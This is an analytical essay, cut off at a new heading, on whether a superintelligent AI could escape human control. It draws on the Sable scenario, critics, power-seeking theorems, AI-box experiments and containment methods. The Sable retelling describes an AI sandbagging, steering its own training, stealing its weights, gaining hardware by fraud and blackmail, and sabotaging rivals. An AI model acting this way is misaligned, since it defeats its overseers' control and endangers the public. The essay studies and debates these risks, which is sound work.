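# Whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control by copying itself and working on escape and survival in parallel

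## The scenario in the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task) using anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.

Most of the book is argument, but three chapters in the middle tell the story of an AI named Sable. Sable escapes its maker's control, starts a copy of itself where nobody supervises it, and then works on many projects at once so that nobody will be able to stop it. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours retells the story in a video. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to the nonprofit's introduction to the video, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026).

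Whether an AI could escape as Sable does is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone. An AI has escaped when it is running, and can keep running, somewhere its developer can neither supervise it nor switch it off. It might do little harm after escaping, or a great deal without ever leaving its developer's computers.

### What there is to copy

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, starts as a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by running a fairly simple procedure over trillions of words for months, gradually changing the numbers until the model does its tasks well. The numbers at the end of training are the model's weights. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at 500 billion numbers.

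The weights are a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer. For a large model, that computer needs GPUs, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Each running process of the model is called an instance, or copy, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, each serving a different customer. An instance that only answers questions is a chatbot. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it act over many steps, for example by sending email, or by running code, reading the result and choosing what to run next.

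Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so a copy of the file contains all of it. People can't be copied this way. Nobody can read a surgeon's knowledge out of her brain, and a second surgeon takes decades to raise and train. Kraus lists the ability to replicate in minutes among the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity.

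Copying has two limits, though, and Sable runs into both. Each copy needs its own GPUs. The weights hold only what the model learned in training, so what an instance works out afterwards reaches the other copies only if it leaves notes for them or further training changes the weights.

### What Sable does

The story opens in the near future, as a company named Galvanic finishes training a model called Sable. Unlike the models of 2025, Sable has a human-like long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers, although it talks in English. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the 80,000 Hours video series AI in Context, collects the passages with page numbers.

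To find out what the new model can do, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours and gives it a large batch of hard mathematical problems. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the model produces over 1 trillion vectors that night, equivalent to fourteen thousand years of human thought, and their arithmetic is correct. At 100 vectors a second on each GPU, the total is about 1.15 trillion. If each vector counts as one English word, a person who thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, or about 70 million words a year, would need some 14,300 years to match a trillion vectors. The calculation doesn't show whether a vector should count as one word. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a vector may hold more meaning than a word, which would make the human equivalent longer, but a trillion words of thought could also contain a great deal of repetition.

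Only part of the night goes to the mathematics. In the outline of the plot in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, Sable assigns roughly 13,000 parallel thought-processes to the problems and uses the rest to acquire knowledge and improve its own ways of thinking, because its training has rewarded both habits. Galvanic has also trained Sable not to escape, with methods that worked on earlier models. During the night those safeguards fail. Sable concludes that it would get more of what it wants if Galvanic no longer constrained it. ("Want" has a thin meaning here. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word as one might of a chess program, which defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, whatever may or may not be going on inside it.)

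Sable still has no direct access to the internet, and its run will end in the morning. But Galvanic plans to train it further the next day on the answers it has produced. The training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to make the kind of thinking that led to good answers more likely. Sable therefore shapes its thinking during the run so that the training will also strengthen the thoughts it wants its future instances to have. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, because a proof would attract too much attention. The next morning, the engineers like the results and run the training, which strengthens those thoughts as Sable planned.

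Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and instances on the customers' networks start to coordinate, aiming first for independence. They steal the weights from Galvanic. Researchers call this self-exfiltration, meaning that a model moves its own weights to machines its developer does not control. The file is eight terabytes, according to SuperSummary. At two bytes per weight, a common format, that is about four trillion weights, eight times as many as in Kraus's example. The instances then get hold of 2,000 GPUs, also according to SuperSummary, through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. That is one percent of the hardware used in the overnight run. How many copies it could hold depends on the size of the model and on the chips.

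One instance now runs on this hardware around the clock, unmonitored, and directs all the others. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the same account in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), with stolen cryptocurrency paying for rented cloud computers. At this point the AI has escaped. Galvanic could have stopped it earlier by withdrawing the product, but a recall would now shut down the customers' instances and leave the coordinator running.

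The coordinator spreads instead of making itself more intelligent straight away. It has the same problem its makers had, that more training might change its goals, and it cannot yet redesign itself by hand while keeping them. Galvanic is preparing Sable-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that imitates the large one, and Sable replaces the small model's weights with weights of its own choosing. Once Galvanic sells Sable-mini to the public, Sable can talk through it to people in nearly every household and office.

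Over the next five months or so the instances pursue several projects side by side:

- **Money.** They take freelance jobs under false identities and run scams.
- **Human helpers.** They befriend lonely people, work through human go-betweens, influence lobbyists and supply criminal groups with tools.
- **Laboratories.** They look for a way into biological research, partly through bribes and funding and partly by promoting laboratories that robots can run. They also have a human intermediary install advanced robots in a remote barn.
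- **Rivals.** They sabotage other companies' AI projects, since a competing AI could become as dangerous to Sable as Galvanic once was. Some military laboratories stay out of reach because their networks have no connection to the outside.

Sable does not depend on any one of these. In its work on laboratories alone, it pursues four or five routes, and if one fails, it continues with the others.

Sable then causes the release of a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors are desperate for treatments and short of workers, so they give Sable most of the world's computing power and a growing share of jobs. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals. It soon becomes a superintelligence and uses the planet's matter and energy in ways that kill every human.

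During the theft of the weights, the search for GPUs and the long period in hiding, Sable is an extremely capable AI but not yet a superintelligence. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic might simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story could then have jumped from the overnight run to the final chapter. They preferred "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", partly because it let them show how many options an escaped AI would have. The scenario therefore makes a stronger claim than the book's thesis needs, which is that an AI could escape and stay free before reaching its full strength. It also makes experiments on today's models more relevant, because those models are closer to Sable in its first week than to a superintelligence.

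### Two meanings of "parallel"

On the night of the test, Sable runs as one mind on 200,000 GPUs. Galvanic's scientists speak of a "parallel scaling law", which means that Sable thinks better, as well as getting more done, when it has more machines. Yudkowsky and Soares invented this law for the story. They compare Sable to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. AI in Context counts parallel scaling among the abilities that today's most powerful models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years.

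The video uses the word in its ordinary sense. Its Sable runs as many separate copies, as current models do, and a copy that learns something has to send it to the others. The video also makes several other changes, some to fit the plot into 40 minutes and some to bring Sable closer to existing systems.

| | Book | Video |
|---|---|---|
| How Sable runs during the test | One mind spread over 200,000 GPUs | Many separate copies |
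| What it reasons in | Vectors of 16,384 numbers | Tokens, the words and pieces of words that current models produce |
| How it changes its later versions | It influences the training that Galvanic carries out | It trains its own weights |
| Memory | Human-like long-term memory | No such feature |
| Other versions of itself | Sable-mini, and a specialist in biomedicine that follows orders | Left out |

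Each GPU produces 5.76 million vectors in 16 hours, which at the book's rate is 30 days of human thought. If the GPUs host separate copies, the night's work equals that of 200,000 people working for one month each. It equals one person thinking for 14,000 years only if the parallel scaling law holds. A large group with a month to work can try an enormous number of approaches, but it may never have an idea that takes one mind a lifetime to reach.

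Alexander calls the device a "deus ex machina". He grants that such a law is not especially implausible, but objects that it moves the story from a world where many competing AIs improve over years, with time to catch them misbehaving, to one where a single AI turns from safe to dangerous overnight. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the law likely, it is their real disagreement with more moderate observers and they should defend it at length, and that otherwise it is hard to see why they included it.

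The objection is strong against the first night, where the law explains how Sable becomes clever enough to make a plan that works, but weaker against the rest of the plot. Once customers have the model, even the book's Sable consists of many instances on many networks, with a coordinator that presumably gains something from its 2,000 GPUs but cannot be everywhere. From then on, the book's plot depends on separate copies keeping to one plan and trusting each other's messages, roughly as the video's does. AI in Context says it made its changes partly because more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation, without a breakthrough in design. The retelling is easier to compare with real systems, but it is still a story and assumes that the copies cooperate.

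### Illustration and prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that events will go as they do for Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that each added detail makes a story about the future more likely to be wrong. They set theirs close to the present because that made it easier to write, not because they are sure the danger is close. They also sketch three other ways the story could begin. In one, researchers find a better way for AIs to learn or remember. In another, progress stalls for years until someone discovers a new algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AIs slowly take over more of the economy while people patch each problem as it comes up, until, on an ordinary day, the AIs have become able to push humanity aside if they act together. No one would need to steal any weights in that version, since the AIs would already be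 running nearly everything.

The book does predict the outcome. Its closing note on the story, quoted by SuperSummary, compares humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can say which moves Stockfish will make, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". The prediction assumes that companies and countries keep racing to build superintelligent AI. The technology in the final chapter falls between a prediction and an illustration. The companion site, If Anyone Builds It, calls the ending an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", which is a claim about what physics would allow a superintelligence to do.

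The copying, the theft and the 2,000 GPUs are all part of the illustration, which makes the scenario hard to test. If someone proved that no model could get eight terabytes out of a well-run company, that would rule out Sable's escape, but Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable took one route among many. Their confidence rests on the claim that almost all the routes end in the same place, which they support with the argument in the first part of the book. The reply is fair up to a point, but if disproving a step in the story doesn't count against their claim, the story can't count as evidence for it just because its steps look plausible. Researchers would have to examine each route separately, and the claim about all of them gets weaker with every route that turns out to be closed.

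Kraus argues that every obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could have made things harder for it, for instance by stopping at the first warning signs, guarding the weights better, or having cheap AI models read everything that a more powerful one writes. Kraus also finds the world around Sable hard to believe. Galvanic does no real safety testing, its customers ask for none, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's attacks but blame human hackers every time, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague.

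The If Anyone Builds It piece *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says that the book places Galvanic toward "the more paranoid end of the spectrum", with AI supervisors and traps to catch misbehavior, so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to a cynical picture of the industry. It expects the most reckless real company, which is the one that matters, to take fewer precautions. This does not quite answer Kraus, who asks why nobody examined the model thoroughly before selling it. Supervisors and traps guard against misbehavior while the company has the model under observation. The answer also leaves out everyone outside Galvanic. Sable's coordinator survives for three years on stolen or rented machines, partly because the police, the cloud companies and the intelligence services never think to look for it.

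## The case that a superintelligence would get out

Behind Sable's story is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about any AI far more capable than people, and the part that concerns escape has four premises:

1. The AI will have goals its makers did not intend.
2. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running and gains resources.
3. A superintelligence will find ways out that humans have not thought of.
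4. Only one of those ways has to work.

Together they give the AI a reason to leave and the means to do it, and they put its keepers at a disadvantage. The keepers must block every route, including ones they can't imagine, because a single escape is enough. Once a copy is running elsewhere, closing the gap it came through doesn't stop it.

The argument needs all four of its premises to be true, so doubts about each one add up. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and treats the four as independent, should be about 66 percent sure of them all. Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the escape alone, they would need to be almost 99 percent sure of each premise. The premises support one another, since a more intelligent AI is more likely both to see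 what would serve its goals and to find a way out, but that is still a lot of confidence to have in any of them. A defender of the book points out in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that optimism also depends on several assumptions, and that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure they are all true, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for far more than 10 percent.

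### Goals nobody chose

The book supports its premise about goals mainly with a comparison to evolution, which Alexander retells. Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who use contraception, join monasteries and try to work out quantum gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to be just as indirect. A company would reward an AI for following instructions or pleasing users, and the AI would end up with wants that led to good scores in training but lead to different behavior once it has more options.

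Researchers have seen this on a small scale. The philosopher Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a program that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such cases are good evidence about language models, which have learned from a vast amount of human writing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumors because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

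A model that can explain why something is wrong might still do it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, so an AI could understand morality perfectly and not care about it. This is a claim about what is possible, not about what training on human writing usually produces.

Thorstad also points out that an AI would count as "misaligned" even if it were only slightly too keen on people drinking green tea. In that weak sense, the premise is almost certainly true. But an AI would escape only if its unintended goals outweighed whatever it had learned about obeying its makers, and that is much less certain.

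### Why almost any goal would favor escape

The argument about survival and resources is older than the book. In a March 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can't play chess while it is off, which makes almost anything better than being off by its own standard. More resources would also let it play more chess. Omohundro expected such a system to treat any barrier against changing its own code as another problem to solve, and the same reasoning applies to a barrier against leaving.

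The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which suggests that designers might be able to counteract them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why that might be hard. Seeking power often leads to results that trainers reward, so if trainers punish power-seeking wherever they notice it, the model may learn to seek power discreetly.

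Bostrom developed the idea into a thesis called instrumental convergence. He argues that some intermediate aims help an agent in most situations, whatever its final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can require unlimited resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use everything else it can get to keep checking that there are 32, as long as it has no better use for those resources.

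Bostrom also notes that a program that can copy itself exactly has reason to protect its goals, in whichever copy carries them, but little reason to protect any one running process. Such an AI might let a company stop one of its instances, but it would have a strong reason to put a copy out of reach before the company retrained the model or deleted the weights.

But Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion applies to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks easy ways to gain resources, or has competitors of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to take more. An AI still inside a company's data center may well be in that position.

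### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical form to the idea that Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for in words. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

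Turner and colleagues then ask how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states and stay there: shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown gets the top reward in only two. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms, shutdown gets the top reward in one case out of a hundred. They also prove a general version. If the set of possible futures after one choice contains a copy of the set after another, then, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many shufflings of the rewards favor the first choice as favor the second.

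They also define how much power a state gives the agent:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

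The theorem applies to finite worlds and to agents that act optimally, and it gives every shuffling of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimal behavior and requires only that someone could direct the agent toward different outcomes by changing a setting. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction holds for trained systems only insofar as they pursue the reward their trainers used.

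Thorstad challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and two states lie outside it, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 98 cases out of 100. By the same theorem, the agent would then usually enter Dreamland and stay there. So either designers can easily make shutdown attractive, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do. The second seems right. Neither training nor upbringing assigns values at random, so it isn't luck that someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her.

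A superintelligence would still have a reason to survive and gain resources, but we don't know how strong that reason would be. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of an AI's incentive but not its strength "yields an incentive, not a prediction". Thorstad, for example, would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because he cares about other things too.

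The bank example weakens the case for human extinction more than the case for escape, because an AI that would never do anything as drastic as causing extinction might still copy itself to another machine if it saw little wrong in that. The example still shows how much the argument about survival depends on the premise about goals. An AI with unintended goals has every reason to leave if it has no scruples, but ordinary scruples might keep it from leaving.

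### The chess comparison

Asked how the AI would get out, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the comparison with Stockfish, whose win is predictable though its moves are not. They explain why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's companion website. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but can predict the winner just by knowing which player sees more of what follows from the rules. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, its opponent has probably missed something.

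This is plainly true in chess. *Just how good are modern chess computers* puts Stockfish 17's rating at 3640, roughly 800 points above the best human players. Under the standard rating formula, a human that far behind would be expected to score about one point in every hundred games.

But a chess game starts with equal forces. A superintelligence in a data center starts with no hardware of its own, no money and no legal rights, and people control its electricity. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how a handicap would affect AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by roughly 2,000, from about 3500 to 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it nearly every time. This estimate comes from arithmetic on ratings rather than actual games, and a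 program trained to play from behind might do much better. Still, how easy it is to predict "you will lose" depends on the size of the handicap as well as the gap in skill.

Small forces sometimes win from terrible starting positions. Kokotajlo (2020) gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and went on to defeat the Aztec empire. Readers objected that disease was a major cause of the victory. Kokotajlo first added a caveat and then, after reading three long histories, withdrew it. Examples like this don't show how often such ventures succeed, since the ones that failed are less famous.

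An escape attempt also differs from chess in having no fixed rules that both sides know, which could help either the AI or the humans. The AI might discover moves that nobody knew existed, and humans can change the rules partway through, for example by cutting the electricity. A chess program can practice on millions of games because it can simulate every move exactly, whereas a plan to deceive a company or enter a network depends on people and machines that the AI has never encountered. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* objects to takeover stories that treat intelligence as power, arguing that it is only potential power, which someone has to turn into results, often painstakingly.

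In chess, the weaker side can sometimes build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that no attack can break through, however well the other side plays. Stockfish has had trouble recognizing fortresses, as discussed under *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, but it still beats every human. Sealing a computer in concrete would similarly contain an AI running on it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they doubt that anyone would want to keep an AI that way.

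### Alice and the sealed box

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, also on the companion website, says that stopping an AI from affecting the world is not that hard. Developers could bury its computers in a dozen meters of concrete and let nobody near them. But that AI would be "safe, but useless", because it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything for anyone. To benefit from it, its makers have to open a channel, and any channel that lets the AI do good also lets it do harm.

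Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to one person, Alice. Its makers hope to get miraculous new technology through her, so she will have to build things that no human could have designed and that she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through Alice just by having her do her job. This argument doesn't require the AI to persuade her of anything, though people often take the example to be about persuasion. Yudkowsky does also think that a clever enough AI could talk its way out. He once played the AI in a private chat against someone who had bet $20 on keeping it in, and Yudkowsky won.

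The dilemma is real, but there are many options between its two sides. Channels differ in how much they let through and in how well people can check it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof without anyone trusting its author. Nobody could do the same for a machine that works on unknown principles, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the attempt to inspecting the technology of advanced aliens who have a strong reason to trick you. They argue that such machines are what companies want. A narrow channel is therefore much safer than a wide one, but it rules out most of what people would want a superintelligence to do.

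Alice's case also falls short of an escape. The AI still runs only in its box, where its makers can switch it off, unless one of the things she has built gives it somewhere else to run.

Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate about boxing AIs quaint, because companies don't box them. Companies train their AIs on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to email and the web because such products earn more. Alexander agrees, and thinks "lol" is the only reasonable answer left to the claim that nobody would let an AI online.

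### A sudden jump and the missing failures

Many critics accept that a true superintelligence would be hard to contain. They disagree about how AI would get from today's models to one so advanced that nothing people had learned along the way would help. In *More Was Possible*, a review published in *Asterisk* magazine in September 2025, Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a fast takeoff (a rapid, sharp rise from below human ability to far above it) but barely introduces the idea and never defends it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier replies that if AI improves continuously, today's systems can teach us about later ones, and there will be more than one shot.

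Alexander's complaint about the parallel scaling law has the same source. He still doesn't understand why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sudden change, even after arguing with them about it.

Yudkowsky said in reply to an early version of Collier's review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that technology sometimes advances in leaps. In 2021, experts said that AI would not master human language soon, and ChatGPT appeared the next year.

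Yudkowsky is right that none of the four premises is about how fast AI improves. However slowly it improves, some model will be the first that can escape, and nobody will have tested their defenses on one like it. But the speed of progress affects how good those defenses are. If progress is gradual, the first model able to escape will be only slightly more capable than models people have already studied, and those earlier models could help guard it. That makes it much harder to believe that the new model will find escape routes nobody has thought of.

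In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that less capable AIs could patch superficial flaws in the world's networks, but an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. If some routes were closed, the superintelligence would use others. It might found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. This reply assumes a wide gap between the AI trying to get out and the best AI that people can trust, and Collier wants them to defend that assumption.

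Gradual progress should also produce failed escapes. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that Collier considers relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more power-seeking over years, with plenty of chances to catch them in the act, whereas the Sable scenario includes no such chances.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that models have already tried and failed to escape in laboratory tests, and that people dismissed the results because the attempts were rare and the settings contrived. They expect later attempts to be a little more competent but no longer news. People may never see a clear warning, they argue, because the damage AIs cause would not grow in proportion to their progress toward superintelligence, and a real superintelligence would not fail when it tried to escape. Any disaster that did alarm people would almost have to come from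 a weaker AI. If a terrorist had used that AI, companies could blame the terrorist or argue that a smarter model would have refused to help.

They also doubt that companies would learn the right lesson. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when a model misbehaves, AI developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

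This defends the book's conclusion but gives up part of its story. If weaker AIs will try to escape and fail, the danger depends partly on how people respond, and they could respond better. A company that has caught a hundred clumsy attempts also knows something about which barriers hold and which kinds of training make attempts more common, even if it can't explain why. Collier thinks this knowledge will carry over to more capable models, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it will fail the first time it matters.

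## The case that it could be contained

Some barriers hold even against a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to find ways out that nobody has imagined. No amount of thought will keep a program running on a computer without electricity, or let it reliably guess a random number that it has no information about. People who think containment is possible start from limits like these. They treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker with limits, and they want to design its containment so that escaping would require something it cannot do.

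### Leaky programs and boxed AIs

Computer scientists were trying to confine programs long before any program was intelligent. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs private data through someone else's program and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can send its owner a bill whose amount carries information. It can also make the computer more or less busy in a pattern that another program on the same machine can observe. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody designed for communication, a covert channel.

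Total isolation would prevent leaks, but few useful programs can work that way. Lampson thought that covert channels could be blocked, but that this might require deliberately slowing the program down. A customer who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much information got out. Designers of AI containment still have to choose between slowing a system down and accepting some leakage.

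In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing whether a person could be talked into releasing a confined AI. He played five games in which he took the part of the AI and argued by private chat with a gatekeeper for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win just by refusing to release him until the time ran out. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favors, and both players agreed to keep the conversation secret. By his own account, he won the first two games, then played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

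Three wins in five games is a tiny sample. If every gatekeeper had the same chance of giving in, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The gatekeepers were also unusual, because they volunteered feeling sure they would refuse. Yudkowsky's wins are more impressive for that, and because he is not a superintelligence. But his gatekeepers risked some money rather than the world, and because the conversations are secret, nobody else can check what changed their minds. The games do show that a confident person with sole power to open the box is a poor safeguard, but they can't show that every arrangement of people would be.

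Ten years later, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. These included isolating it physically, resetting it between questions and comparing the answers of several oracles. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Like the boxed AI that talks only to Alice, an oracle can act through people.

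### A bounded attacker

The idea returned in 2025 at RAND, an American policy research organization. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker, starting with a threat model, a precise description of what the attacker can do. They object to treating it as all but omnipotent, a view they find in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Omnipotence is useless as a threat model because nothing could defend against it. After writing the threat model, the engineers look for primitives, basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combine them by fixed rules into a system that people can still use.

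Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for primitives in three kinds of limits:

- **Computational complexity.** Some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out. A common type of encryption key has 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.
- **Information theory.** Nobody can extract from data what the data do not contain, however long they study it.
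- **The physical world.** Moving an object takes energy, time and something to move it with. An AI that wants a cable plugged in needs a robot or a person.

The second of these limits is firmer than the first because it doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. The first holds only if the attacker has no shortcut for breaking the cipher. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists for the ciphers in everyday use, so a superintelligence might find one.

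An attacker's abilities can also be limited and still far exceed any human's. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that the human brain is not at the physical limit of learning efficiency. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and they have to coordinate through language. A limit therefore protects a safeguard only if an attacker would have to exceed the limit to defeat the safeguard. No law of physics protects a safeguard that relies on a guard spotting lies.

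Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate how such limits could add up with a contest over a secret message. Alice wants to send the message to Bob, and an AI named AIvan wants to read it. (Alice and Bob are cryptographers' usual names for two people who communicate. This Alice is not the one who builds machines for the AI in the box.) AIvan's assumed abilities grow from round to round, and each time Alice and Bob add a defense.

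At first AIvan can discover keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. Later they put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, metal that blocks radio waves, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and they fall back on the one-time pad, an encryption method more than a century old.

A one-time pad is a list of random letters (or bits) at least as long as the message. Suppose Alice wants to send WAIT and the next four letters on the pad are MQBK. She numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds each pad letter to the matching letter of the message, going back to 0 after 25. W is 22 and M is 12, which add up to 34. Subtracting 26 leaves 8, which is I. The whole message becomes IQJD. Bob has the same pad, subtracts MQBK and reads WAIT.

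AIvan intercepts IQJD and can try all 456,976 possible four-letter keys in an instant. It doesn't help. The key UBFQ turns IQJD into OPEN, and QXVO turns it into STOP. For every four-letter message there is exactly one key that produces it, and every key was equally likely, so AIvan ends up with a complete list of four-letter messages and no reason to prefer any of them. In symbols:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(ciphertext | message) × P(message) / P(ciphertext) = P(message)

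The ciphertext AIvan intercepts has a probability of 1 in 456,976 whatever the message, so the two terms cancel. AIvan may already have had good reason to expect WAIT, but intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change its estimate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949. It applies to any attacker with any computer, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message except its length.

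The proof needs several conditions:

- The key must be truly random. If a program stretches a short starting number into a long key, there are fewer possible keys than messages, and AIvan can begin to rule messages out.
- The key must stay secret.
- The key must be at least as long as the message.
- Alice and Bob must never use any part of it twice. If they do, AIvan can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between two real messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages in the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of its pads.

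The one-time pad is inconvenient because someone has to generate a random key as long as all the messages combined, deliver it by hand, and guard it at both ends. Most of the world therefore relies on ciphers with short keys, which lack the pad's proof of security.

The pad's protection is also narrow. It stops AIvan from reading the message while it travels from Alice to Bob, but AIvan can still see that Alice sent something, when she sent it and how long it was. The pad alone doesn't stop anyone from altering the message on the way, so Alice and Bob need a separate check for that. Above all, it doesn't protect Alice, Bob or their machines. The message exists in plain form before she encrypts it and after he decrypts it, and there is a copy of the pad at each end. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribes, extortion, planted employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins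 among the ways to attack an AI company, and encryption does little against any of them.

The example also differs from the problem of escape because AIvan stands between two people who can trust each other, while an AI in a box is one of the parties communicating, and its guards have to read what it writes. A one-time pad could keep the guards' conversations private, or protect the order to switch the AI off, but it can't make the AI's own messages safe to read.

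### Air gaps, narrow channels and several keyholders

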